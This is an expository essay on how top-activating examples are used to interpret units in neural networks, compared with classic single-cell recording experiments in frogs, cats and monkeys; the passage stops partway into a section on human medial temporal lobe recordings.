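# How top-activating examples came to be evidence of what a network unit means

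## What it means to read a unit by its strongest inputs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does this through layers of small calculating elements called units, each of which produces a number for every input. Nobody gives the units meanings in advance. Training adjusts the connections between them until the network's outputs are accurate enough, so anyone who wants to know how the network works has to find out what individual units respond to. A common way is to collect the inputs for which a unit produces its highest numbers and name what they have in common. Neuroscientists have studied brain cells in much the same way since the 1950s.

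*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents software that shows what happens inside an image classifier while it runs. The classifier had learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. Its fifth layer has 256 channels, and each channel applies one learned filter across the whole picture, which gives a grid of 13 by 13 numbers. For channel 151, the software showed the nine image patches from the training set that had produced the highest numbers. All nine showed human faces, and Yosinski and colleagues called the channel a face detector. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network had learned to detect them without face labels.

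The nine patches alone would have led to a slightly wrong label, though. When Yosinski and colleagues fed in other pictures, channel 151 also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions, so "human face" would have been too narrow. Channel 2 of the same layer is harder to label. Its top nine images all show dog faces, which suggests the name "dog face detector", but the channel also responds to flowers on a blanket, and none of the nine images contains a flower.

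### The vocabulary

A *unit* is any element of a network that yields one number for a given input. It may be a single neuron. In an image network it is often a whole channel, which is how *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the word. It may also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons in one layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats directions as the general case, in which a single neuron is the direction that puts all its weight on that neuron.

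A unit's output is a number called its *activation*. The counterpart in a brain cell is the firing rate, the number of electrical impulses it sends per second. Authors mix these vocabularies freely. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), for example, state in a footnote to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. It is safer to keep "cell" for brains and "unit" for networks, because some methods work on only one of the two.

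The *receptive field* is the part of the input that can change a cell's or unit's response. A neuron early in an image network depends on a few neighbouring pixels, while one near the output may depend on the whole picture. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* treats the receptive field as the key parameter linking an output feature to a region of the input. Receptive fields are also why displays of a unit's strongest inputs often show patches rather than whole photographs.

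Neuroscientists describe a cell's response to a changing stimulus with a *tuning curve*. They vary one property, such as the orientation of an edge, and plot the cell's firing rate against it. Hubel and Wiesel found that many cells in the cat's visual cortex respond most at one orientation and less and less as the edge turns away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve. A cell's *preferred stimulus* is the one that drives it hardest among those tested, so a new stimulus can replace it. *Selectivity* is how far a cell or unit responds to one kind of input and not to others. A flat tuning curve means the cell is not selective for that property, and its response carries no information about it.

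There is a result about tuning curves that bears directly on the habit of looking at the strongest responses. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, review how precisely a cell's firing rate distinguishes one stimulus from its neighbours. The usual measure is the Fisher information J. If θ is the orientation of the edge, f(θ) is the tuning curve, and the noise in the response is additive and Gaussian with a variance of 1, then

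J(θ) = f′(θ)²

which is the square of the curve's slope. At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero. So the cell gives no information about small changes in orientation at its preferred orientation, and gives the most on the flanks. For a Gaussian bell that falls to zero far from the peak, the steepest point lies one standard deviation out, where the rate is about 61% of its maximum. Someone who studies only the strongest responses is studying a stretch of the curve where small differences in the stimulus hardly change the response. The flanks have an ambiguity of their own, because two edges tilted by the same angle to either side of the preferred orientation produce the same rate, and it takes other cells to tell them apart.

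Finally, a *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier. According to Olah and colleagues, it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article, lists cats, foxes and cars for the same unit. Even for a unit this well known, two descriptions published less than three years apart differ slightly.

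A unit that responds to varied inputs is not necessarily polysemantic, because a single concept may cover them all. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of an output unit for the class "grocery store", which must respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront, though the two look nothing alike. The paper calls such a unit multifaceted. Whether a unit counts as multifaceted or polysemantic depends on whether a person can think of a concept that covers its inputs, so two observers may classify the same unit differently.

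### The ranking procedure

Call the unit's activation on an input x by the name f(x). The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of inputs D, the *probing dataset*.
2. Run every x in D through the network and record f(x).
3. Sort the inputs by f(x) and keep the k inputs with the highest values. Call this set T.
4. Look at the members of T and name what they share.

Formally, T has k members, and f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every x in T and every x′ in D outside T. The members of T are the unit's *top-activating exemplars*. Nine is a traditional value for k in work on images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed nine for each channel, with the matching image patches.

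A channel requires one more choice because it has a separate activation a(x, p) at each position p in the image. The usual approach is to define f(x) as the maximum of a(x, p) over all positions and to display the image patch around the position where the maximum occurs. *Feature Visualization* presents the choice between one neuron at one position and the entire channel as part of the wider question of what one wants examples of, and different answers give different pictures.

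Steps 1 to 3 are mechanical once D, k and f are fixed, but they leave out a lot. A kind of input that is missing from D cannot appear in T, however strongly the unit would respond to it. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that the space of possible images is vast and that many informative ones may not exist in any collection. T is also a tiny fraction of D. The 2012 ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million images, so a top nine includes roughly one image in 144,000.

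Sorting also discards the activation values. The display looks the same whether the top nine images activate the unit far more than the tenth or only slightly more. Replacing f with any strictly increasing function of f, such as its square or logarithm when f is positive, would not change the exemplars. Two units can therefore have the same top nine images even if one barely responds to the rest of the dataset and the other responds at almost full strength to half of it.

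A person carries out step 4, and nothing in the procedure constrains what they write down. Nine photographs always share many properties. Nguyen and colleagues (2019) mention a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a tree branch, which leaves unclear whether it responds to the bird or the branch. More such pictures do not settle this if birds in the dataset usually sit on branches.

### Three claims that one display can serve

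Researchers use top-activating examples to support at least three claims about a unit: what activates it most, what it responds to in general, and what it contributes to the network's output. Each claim needs different evidence, but a short label like "face detector" can imply all three.

The finding that human faces gave channel 151 its highest activations on ImageNet comes directly from the procedure, so there is very little to doubt apart from the naming step. It applies only to the dataset D, and an image from elsewhere might activate the channel more strongly than all nine. One way to avoid relying on the dataset is to construct an image by optimisation, starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what only accompanies the causes. It concedes that,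 without constraints, the method produces noisy images unlike any the network processes in use.

A description of what a unit responds to in general covers the whole range of f, but the exemplars are evidence only about the top of that range. Suppose every member of T has some property c, such as containing a dog face. "Dog face detector" could still be a bad description for two reasons. The unit may also respond, somewhat less strongly, to inputs without c, as channel 2 did to flowers. Or it may fail to respond to many inputs with c, which no display of exemplars would show because those inputs would never rank near the top.

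Bau and colleagues tested for both kinds of error. They took a network trained to classify scenes (airfields, kitchens, ski resorts) and labelled its units automatically. For each unit, they marked the image regions where the activation exceeded a threshold, set so that only 1% of positions passed. They compared these regions with the regions that a separate segmentation model had marked for each of 1,825 visual concepts. The score was the area the two regions shared, divided by the total area they covered. They labelled each unit with its best-scoring concept and displayed it with the five images that activated it most.

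Bau and colleagues labelled unit 150 in the last convolutional layer "airplane". The regions where the unit was highly active and the regions showing airplanes shared 9.0% of their combined area, and anything above 4% counted as a match. They also checked the label on ImageNet, whose images the network had never seen. A rule that answered "airplane" whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4 reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. So the label does predict the unit's behaviour on new pictures, with an error rate of about one in seven. This is much more useful to know than what a row of airplane photographs shows, and the photographs could not have supplied it.

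A unit's strongest inputs don't show how much it contributes to the output, because a unit can respond reliably to snow while later layers make no use of its response. To measure the contribution, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see how the output changes. Bau and colleagues removed units by forcing their activation to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one scene class from all the others. Removing the four units (of 512 in the layer) that mattered most for "ski resort" lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing twenty lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The four units were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees.

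In that experiment, Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at the labels only afterwards. The agreement between the damage and the labels is therefore evidence that the labels describe something the network uses. Exemplars alone would have shown that a unit responds to snow, but its effect on "ski resort" would have been a guess.

The second network generates pictures instead of classifying them, and one of its units is active wherever a lamp shade appears. Its top-activating images look exactly like those of a lamp-shade detector in a classifier. But the unit activates before the picture exists, so it cannot be detecting the lamp shade and is instead part of the calculation that draws it.

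### How the studies differ

Which of these claims a study can support depends on who picks the inputs, whether anyone varies them afterwards, and whether there is a control for comparison.

The inputs may come from an experimenter with a hypothesis, from a dataset, or from an optimisation algorithm. An experimenter can test only ideas that someone has already had. A dataset can turn up surprises, but it also contains its own correlations, such as birds appearing with branches.

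Varying the inputs can break such correlations. Olah and colleagues did this with a family of units in InceptionV1 that they believed were curve detectors. The ImageNet images with the highest activations contained curves at the expected orientation, and images with moderate activations tended to contain imperfect curves or curves slightly off that orientation. They then tested the units on artificial images, varying the orientation, curvature and background of the curves, and found no strong response to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated the ImageNet images, the activation of one unit faded as that of the unit for the next orientation increased. They allowed that some other stimulus might also activate the units, since these and several further tests only made it likely that any such stimulus is rare or has a weak effect.

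Every function from images to numbers has nine highest-scoring images, even if nobody would say the function represents anything. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in a layer often seem interpretable too, although less often than single neurons do. Someone who finds a theme in a unit's top nine images therefore needs to know, as a control, how often people find themes in the top nine images of a random direction.

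## Single-cell recording with stimuli chosen by the experimenter

Physiologists who recorded from the eye in the 1930s worked on one cell at a time. They made each stimulus themselves and could show only as many as they had time for before the cell died. When they found something that made a cell fire, they altered it to see which of its properties mattered. Ranking pictures by how strongly they activate a unit does not include this step, so the physiologists' work is a useful standard for judging that method.

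### A recording session

A nerve cell's electrical impulses, or spikes, are all about the same size, so its response varies in how many it fires and how fast. A microelectrode is a wire or glass tube with a tip fine enough to pick up the spikes of a single cell. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, used platinum-iridium wires 10 to 15 micrometres thick. He passed the electrode through the wall of a cat's eye to the retina, the sheet of nervous tissue at the back. There he recorded from ganglion cells, which receive signals that begin in the light receptors and send spikes to the brain along the optic nerve.

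An amplifier feeds the signal to an oscilloscope, which draws the spikes, and to a loudspeaker, which makes them audible. The loudspeaker lets experimenters watch and adjust the stimulus while they listen for the cell to fire faster. Kuffler also used the sound to tell what his electrode had touched, since a ganglion cell's spikes have a lower pitch than those of a passing nerve fibre.

The experimenter first finds where on the retina light affects the cell. When recording from rabbits, Barlow and Levick (1965) always began by turning a stationary spot on and off and mapping the receptive field on a board 57 cm from the eye, where one centimetre covers about one degree of the animal's view. The experimenter also needs a baseline, because many cells fire without any stimulus. Kuffler found that cat ganglion cells often fired 20 to 30 spikes per second in the dark, which made small responses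 hard to detect.

After that, recording time limits how many stimuli an experimenter can try. Kuffler's sessions often lasted 15 to 18 hours, and he could record from a single cell for many of them. Earlier preparations were more fragile. The bundles of frog nerve that the American physiologist H. Keffer Hartline dissected in the 1930s rarely worked for more than an hour or two. If a cell needs five three-second presentations of each stimulus, testing every combination of 12 angles, 10 positions and 6 widths requires 720 stimuli and takes three hours. Varying each property in turn, with the other two fixed, requires 28 stimuli and takes seven minutes, but it can miss effects that appear only when two properties change together.

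### Spots of light

Hartline began with the horseshoe crab, whose optic nerve he and Clarence Graham split in 1931 until a single active fibre remained. Such a fibre fired faster in brighter light. He then turned to the frog. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) called the frog results unexpected because different fibres responded to the same light in different ways.

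Hartline described the frog experiments in papers of 1938 and 1940. He cut open a frog's eye, lifted thin bundles of nerve fibres off the retina and split them until only one fibre remained active. Then he shone a small spot of light on the retina. Fewer than 20% of the fibres fired for as long as the light was on. At least half fired a burst when it came on and another when it went off, and were silent in between. The remaining 30% or so fired only when it went off. The three kinds of response became known as "on", "on-off" and "off".

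Hartline then tried to turn one type of response into another. He changed the brightness, kept some frogs in sunlight and others in darkness, warmed the retina, deprived it of oxygen and bathed it in solutions without calcium or potassium. The strength of the responses changed, but the type stayed the same. With possible rare exceptions, the type was also the same wherever in the receptive field the spot fell. Brighter spots strengthened the "off" burst only up to a point. At very high intensities the burst shrank and could disappear, so the brightest light did not produce the strongest response in these fibres.

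For the 1940 paper, Hartline charted where a spot of light 0.05 mm across could produce any spikes in a given fibre. In one example, the region was about a millimetre across at full brightness and much smaller at a hundredth of it. At a thousandth, the spot produced no response anywhere. The charted receptive field therefore depends partly on the spot, and Hartline insisted that anyone describing a field must state the spot's size and intensity and how well the eye had adapted to the dark. He also found that fibres silent under steady light fired a burst when the spot shifted by a few thousandths of a millimetre, or when the thin shadow of a wire moved across a bright patch.

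Kuffler repeated the mapping in cats and found that the response type did depend on position. In one cell, a spot 0.2 mm wide at the centre of the field produced spikes while it was lit. The same spot half a millimetre away produced spikes only after it went off, and at points in between it produced both. Other cells had the reverse arrangement, with "off" responses at the centre and "on" responses around it, and both kinds of receptive field are called centre-surround.

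Kuffler could change the same cell's response from "on" to "on-off" by widening the spot from 0.2 to 3 mm, dimming the background light from 19 to 4 metre-candles, brightening the spot, or moving it about 0.4 mm. Whenever he searched carefully, he found both responses in every field, although some cells seemed purely "on" or purely "off" in bright surroundings. A label such as "on" can therefore depend on test conditions that it leaves out. This does not show that Hartline was wrong about frogs, since Kuffler studied a different species.

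Barlow, an English physiologist, found a related effect in frogs. His *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* (1953) compared light at the centre of a receptive field with light at its edge. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that the effects of the two places add together in "off" fibres but oppose each other in "on-off" fibres, where light at the far edge weakens the response to light at the centre. The receptive fields of the "on-off" fibres were about as large as a fly looks at the distance from which a frog can strike, and Barlow concluded that these fibres "act as fly detectors", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Feature detection (nervous system)*.

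### Moving objects in front of a frog

Lettvin and his colleagues doubted that spots were the right stimulus. Physiologists assumed that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light that falls on it. Lettvin and his colleagues argued that if the nerve cells in the eye instead detect certain patterns, the laws found with small spots "may be true and yet, in a sense, be misleading". A spot has an intensity, a size, a contrast and an edge with a certain curvature, and any of these might make the cell fire. They compared the physiologist to someone trying to learn the code a man uses to report clouds to a weather station. Flashing lights at the man would be useless, even though he sees by light.

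They therefore tried to show the frog as many kinds of things as they could, including objects it might eat and others it would flee. They placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, painted matte grey on the inside, in front of the frog's eye. Magnets held small objects to the inner surface, and an experimenter moved the objects with a larger magnet outside. The stimuli in their illustrations were mainly a black disk about one degree wide and a large black rectangle, but they also used squares, dots, checks and a photograph. They recorded from optic nerve fibres and from the fibres' endings in the brain.

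They sorted nearly all the fibres into four groups and named each group after an operation on the image.

| Operation | What makes the fibre fire | What makes little difference | Approximate width of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detection | A sharp edge that moves into the field and stops there | The edge's shape, the object's size, whether it is lighter or darker than the background | 2° |
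| Net convexity detection | A small dark object that moves relative to its background | How much darker the object is, movement of the background alone | 7° in one example |
| Moving edge detection | Any edge, as long as it moves | The edge's length, whether it is black on white or white on black | 12° |
| Net dimming detection | A sudden loss of light | The overall light level | 15° |

The convexity detectors needed the most tests. Switching the general lighting on or off had no effect. A small object of three degrees or less made them fire as it crossed the field, and if it entered and stopped there, they kept firing for a long time. A tenth of a second of darkness permanently ended this response. The straight edge of a large dark object produced no response. An 8° square moved through a 7° field produced no response with an edge in front, but a good response with a corner in front. The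 response grew as the object's boundary became more curved, and it peaked when the object was about half as wide as the field. Jerky movement produced a stronger response than smooth movement.

An object had to move relative to its background for the fibre to respond. A pattern of dots or checks moving as a whole produced little or no response, but if one dot moved differently from the others, the fibre responded as though that dot were alone. The best demonstration used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph in front of the eye had no effect. When the experimenters put a fly-sized object on it with a magnet and moved only the object, the response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response vanished, so neither the object's appearance nor its movement across the retina was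 enough.

The experimenters also dimmed the light about 300-fold. The fibres' responses to the moving objects changed very little, even when the experimenters could barely see the objects themselves. This is strong evidence that the fibres were not signalling the image's brightness, because fibres that did so should have responded very differently in the dimmer light.

Lettvin and colleagues summarised their method in two steps. The first is to find which kind of stimulus, among those tried, produces the largest response in a fibre. The second is to find which aspect of that stimulus excites the fibre, so that changing everything else makes little difference. A property belongs in the description of the fibre if changing it lowers the response, and can be left out if changing it has no effect. The ranking procedure carries out the first step on a dataset, and a person then guesses the outcome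 of the second from the top few examples.

Hartline's "on" fibres fire while a small bright spot is lit. Lettvin and colleagues found that their contrast detectors did not respond when the general light came on, but behaved exactly as Hartline had reported for his "on" fibres when the light formed a pattern with a sharp edge inside the field. Hartline's rule about spots is correct, but a reader who took it to mean "responds to light" would have chosen the wrong property, because every spot has both light and an edge.

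Lettvin and colleagues sorted the frog's optic nerve fibres into four groups, but they described most responses in words such as "good" and "excellent" and printed sample recordings, so a reader can't tell how much the fibres within a group varied. They chose to name the quality each fibre seems to detect because measuring the effect of curvature alone would mean testing all arrangements of three spots moving in many different ways. Conduction speed and anatomy give the grouping independent support. Moving-edge fibres conduct at about 2 metres per second and dimming fibres at about 10, while the other two kinds are much slower. The four kinds also end at four depths in the frog's brain, and when the experimenters cut an optic nerve and let it regrow for about three months, the fibres returned to the right layers. The evidence is weakest for separating contrast detectors from convexity detectors,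 which conduct at similar speeds and end in layers that are less clearly separate. Lettvin and colleagues also reported fibres with intermediate behaviour.

The names given to the groups of fibres were harder to defend than the groups themselves. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", since such a fibre responds best to a small dark object that enters the field, stops and then moves about intermittently. But the corner of a square wider than the field also makes it fire, so "bug" is too narrow, as "human face" was for Yosinski and colleagues' channel 151. Barlow had used the name "fly detectors" for different fibres, the "on-off" fibres, which Lettvin and colleagues found to respond to any moving edge.

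Barlow objected to the new names too, though he later built a theory on the idea that a strong response signals a feature. In a 1964 paper on rabbits, he, Hill and Levick said they largely agreed with Lettvin's group but "do not feel happy with the names they give their units". Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes the passage. A name like "bug perceiver" includes a claim about what the frog does with the signal. Lettvin and colleagues reported no experiment on whether a frog's strikes at prey depend on these fibres. They knew that a frog will leap at almost any small moving object, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't test it.

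### A glass slide and a bar of light

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wanted to know what happens further along the visual pathway, in the cat's visual cortex. They started with Kuffler's stimuli, the light and dark spots that excited cells in the retina, but cells in the cortex barely responded to them, as the later review *Circuits and Synapses* also notes. In the introduction to their first paper on the subject, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) say that the patterns that work best at one stage of the pathway may no longer work best at the next.

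*The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes an accidental discovery that Hubel and Wiesel made in 1958. They had been recording from one cell for several hours without much success. As they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the ophthalmoscope, the instrument that projected their stimuli, the cell "went off like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker. They worked out that the cell was responding to the thin moving shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot. It responded only when the edge was within a narrow range of angles.

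The experimenters still had to find out which properties of the thin shadow mattered, so they replaced it with a bar, light or dark, still or moving, on a screen facing the cat. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus*, a review of binocular vision, describes the tests. The experimenters adjusted the bar's length, width and contrast until the response was strongest, compared orientations within the receptive field, and tested each eye in turn. A cell's preferred orientation could be horizontal, vertical or oblique. The cats were under anaesthesia, which might have distorted the responses. Hubel's earlier recordings from awake, freely moving cats made this less of a concern, since receptive fields had the same organisation in both conditions.

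In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel drew a further distinction by changing the bar's position. In cells they called simple, a small spot could still map the receptive field, which had an elongated region where light increased firing next to regions where light reduced it. The best stimulus was a narrow bar that filled the first region and stayed out of the others. Complex cells also needed the right orientation, but the bar could lie anywhere in the field, and spots revealed no separate regions. Two cells with the same preferred orientation could therefore belong to different types, and a bar shown in only one position would not distinguish them.

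A simplified model of a simple cell shows why the angle matters so much. Its excitatory strip is 1 unit wide and 4 units long, with inhibitory regions on both sides, and a thin bar 4 units long turns about the strip's centre. If excitation and inhibition are equally strong per unit length of bar, the response is the length inside the strip minus the length outside. The response is 4 when the bar lines up with the strip. Once the bar has turned by an angle θ of more than about 14.5°, the length inside is 1/sin θ, so the response falls to about 1.8 at 20° and to zero at 30°, where half the bar lies outside the strip. The model also explains why spots worked badly, since a spot that fits inside the strip covers about a quarter of its length, and a larger one also covers the inhibitory regions.

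Real cells are less regular, and this arithmetic does not apply to complex cells such as the one that responded to the glass slide. Based only on the cells' responses, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each simple cell receives signals from a row of cells with round fields, and each complex cell from several simple cells with the same orientation.

### Stimuli nobody tried

The flower photograph let Lettvin's group separate the effect of an object's movement from the effect of its movement relative to the background. A collection of stimuli ranked by response could have done so only if it happened to contain matching pairs. Experiments of this kind can show which of the varied properties a cell's response depends on, at least near the preferred stimulus, but they are less reliable further away. Most of the properties were tested one at a time, which can miss interactions between them. In Kuffler's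 cells, for example, whether a given spot produced an "on" or an "on-off" response depended on the background light.

Experimenters learn nothing from this method about stimuli outside the set they chose. For several hours in 1958, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cell that seemed to hardly respond to visual patterns. More careful testing with spots would not have corrected that impression, because none of their chosen stimuli had a straight edge at the right orientation. The cell responded when their equipment happened to produce such an edge. Lettvin's group tried to reduce the problem by showing frogs a wide range of objects, but they picked objects they thought would matter to a frog, which limits their findings.

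The sample of cells is limited too. Kuffler acknowledged that his technique favoured large ganglion cells, though he could not determine by how much. A cell that responds to none of the stimuli may also look damaged or inactive, and an experimenter with a few hours left has good reason to move on to another.

Spots, edges and bars have properties that a person can list, such as width, angle and contrast. In the temporal lobe, further along the visual pathway, physiologists found cells that responded to whole objects, for which nobody had a comparable list of properties to vary.

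## Testing temporal-lobe cells with sets of pictures

Physiologists recording from the temporal lobe had no list of object properties to vary, so they showed each cell a collection of objects and pictures one at a time and looked for the one that produced the strongest response. This is the closest precursor to ranking a dataset by activation, though it used about a hundred pictures rather than a million.

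*Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) describes an attempt by Charles Gross's group to supply a complete list of test shapes. The group started from a circle and added a chosen number of evenly spaced bumps of a chosen height. Adding enough of these patterns together reproduces any outline. Some cells responded only to patterns within a certain range of bump counts. If a cell's response to an outline had equalled the sum of its responses to the patterns that make it up, a modest number of measurements would have predicted its response to every possible outline. But when the group tested compound outlines, the responses were far from the sums, so the cells' responses to the patterns did not predict their responses to outlines built from them.

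### A cell that fired to a hand

Gross's group had come across the other method more than ten years earlier. Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972), in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, recorded from 263 cells in anaesthetised monkeys. The inferotemporal cortex lies low on the side of the brain, and monkeys that lose it on both sides have great trouble learning to tell things apart by sight, although they still see fine detail. The receptive fields were very large. In the main area, TE, half covered more than 409 square degrees, roughly a 20° by 20° square, and all included the centre of gaze.

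The standard stimulus was a slit of light 1° wide. One day, when a cell had not responded to any light stimulus, the experimenters waved a hand at the screen and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts on it. They then ranked everything they had shown by the strength of the response, but found no simple physical property that correlated with the ranking. The ranking did correlate with how closely each shape resembled the shadow of a monkey's hand, a resemblance they noted was "for us", meaning as they judged it. Fingers pointing down produced very little response compared with fingers pointing up or sideways, the orientations in which a monkey usually sees its own hand.

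Gross and colleagues used the whole ranking, including shapes that produced little or no response, and they could cut out a new shape whenever they had a new idea. A display of a unit's top nine images leaves out the weak responses and gives the viewer no way to test new images. The weak point of the Gross study is that the people who judged how much each cutout looked like a hand also knew how the cell had responded to it, and they reported no ratings by anyone else.

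Gross and colleagues called their own stimuli "impoverished". Of the 128 cells that responded to dark shapes, about 50 responded best to a rectangle. For the others, the best shape they found was more complicated. At least three cells responded more to photographs of things like faces and trees than to the standard stimuli, but nobody worked out which features mattered. They also started testing colour by accident, when a cell responded to none of the standard stimuli and someone tried coloured slides. When they later compared colours on 52 cells, brightness could not explain the responses of 19, most of which responded to red but not to green, blue or white. Other cells seemed to respond to almost any shape, but they suggested that some of these might have a specific trigger feature that they had never found.

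Time limited the collection as well. Most cells responded less and less if stimuli came under five seconds apart, and some needed more than 15 seconds. At 15 seconds apart, showing each of 100 pictures ten times takes over four hours. Responses also depended on the animal's state. When the monkey's brain waves became slow, a cell that had been firing briskly would respond weakly or not at all until the experimenters roused the animal with a sound, a smell or a touch. A picture shown during such a period could therefore rank low for reasons unrelated to the picture. Researchers who rank images for a trained image classifier don't have this problem, because the network normally gives the same activation for the same image.

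### Gnostic units and grandmother cells

The hand cell fitted a theory that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed only a few years earlier, in his 1967 book *Integrative Activity of the Brain*. He suggested that the brain contains "gnostic units", single cells that each respond to one familiar thing, such as a particular face. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to three sources: Hubel and Wiesel had shown that cells become more selective along the visual pathway, monkeys with damage to the inferotemporal cortex had specific trouble with visual recognition, and some patients with brain damage lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces. Konorski predicted that cells for faces, hands, places and so on would occupy separate regions of cortex.

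Gross reviewed Konorski's book for *Science* in 1968, and he thinks it probably "primed" his group to notice cells that responded to hands and faces. The hand appeared at the screen by accident, but a group that had never heard of gnostic units might have given up on the cell, or spent the 12 hours testing something other than hands. In 1972 he and his co-authors cited Konorski when they speculated that a cell might respond to a stimulus because of what the stimulus means to the animal. They had no experiment that separated the meaning of a hand from its shape.

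The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerry Lettvin, of the frog experiments, told his students at MIT. In the joke, a brain surgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, drawn or photographed, upright or upside down. The surgeon removes all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, who afterwards remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the joke to 1967 in his abstract and to about 1969 in the body of the article. The later date is more likely, since Roth's novel came out in 1969.

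A grandmother cell, in the strict sense, responds to one complex and meaningful thing in all its forms and to nothing else. An experimenter can test whether a cell responds to all forms of a thing by showing many pictures of it. Pictures can also show that the cell responds to something else, but they can never prove that it responds to nothing else, because no set of pictures covers everything in the world. The face cells that several laboratories later found in monkeys do not meet the definition. According to Gross, even the most selective ones usually also fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, so a particular face may correspond to a pattern of firing across a group of such cells.

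### Reducing an object to its critical feature

A cell's response to a hand does not show which aspect of the hand matters. In *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) report what they call the first systematic survey of inferior temporal cells with both simple stimuli, such as edges and bars, and complex ones, such as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. When a cell responded to something, they tried to isolate the features responsible, partly by imitating the object with paper cutouts. The responses of hand and face cells depended on the arrangement of many specific features, and the cells stayed selective when the stimulus changed size or position.

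Tanaka's laboratory in Japan turned this into a fixed procedure using a computer that could edit images. The procedure tests cells with objects, following the two-step method that Lettvin's group used on frogs in 1959.

1. Isolate the spikes of one cell and show the monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, from different sides and at different angles.
2. Film the objects that work, show the images on a monitor and pick the one that produces the strongest response.
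3. Simplify that image step by step, checking the cell's response each time.
4. Stop at the simplest combination of features that still produces the maximal response. This is the cell's *critical feature*.
5. Alter the critical feature in various ways to see which changes the cell tolerates.

For one cell, the procedure reduced a picture of a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a bar sticking out below it. Another cell responded most to a model of a pear. Tanaka describes its critical feature as a round body and a smaller round head, joined by a smooth concave neck, with the head pointing to ten o'clock. He and his colleagues then altered each part.

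| Change to the critical feature | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Head alone or body alone | No response |
| Square head | No response |
| Body cut in half | Fell by 51% |
| Neck with sharp corners | Fell by 78% |
| Straight neck | Fell by 85% |
| Only the upper right or only the lower left half of the outline | No response |
| Head projecting further or less far, or made wider or narrower | Little change |

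If Tanaka had only ranked his objects, the pear would have come first, and "pear cell" would have seemed a reasonable name but predicted the cell's behaviour poorly. The cell should respond to anything with the right outline, whether or not it is a pear, and might not respond to an upright pear. For most of the cells his laboratory tested, rotating the critical feature by 90° cut the response by more than half.

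After studying hundreds of cells, Tanaka concluded that most cells in this part of the cortex need a moderately complex feature, one more complex than a bar or a patch of colour. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Coding visual images of objects in the inferotemporal cortex of the macaque* (1991), reports that bars or disks of the right size, orientation or colour were enough for most cells in the rear third or quarter of the region, but not for most cells further forward.

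The critical features also worked on other cells, which is one reason to trust them. Tanaka's group found the critical feature of one cell, then tested cells above and below it with that feature, rotated versions of it and control shapes that had not worked on the first cell. When the electrode went straight down, cells through nearly the cortex's whole thickness responded to the same feature or a related one. When it went in at a slant, this held only over about 400 micrometres on average. Neighbouring cells share many of their inputs, so this does not prove that the features are exactly right. But if the simplification had led to an arbitrary fragment of a pear or a bottle, it would be odd for that fragment to work on the neighbours and stop working a fraction of a millimetre away.

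The procedure can miss features when a cell responds to more than one. If a cell responds equally well to a star and to a striped disk, and the best object in the collection contains a star, the experimenter can remove everything except the star without any loss of response. The experimenter then reports the star as the critical feature and misses the striped disk. The reduction could likewise find only one feature for a cell like unit 55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. To find the other, the experimenter would have to repeat the reduction from several different objects.

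### Pictures of Jennifer Aniston

The human recordings come from patients with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. Surgeons often place these electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients. In earlier work they had seen a cell that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, and they designed the new experiment to look for more such cells.

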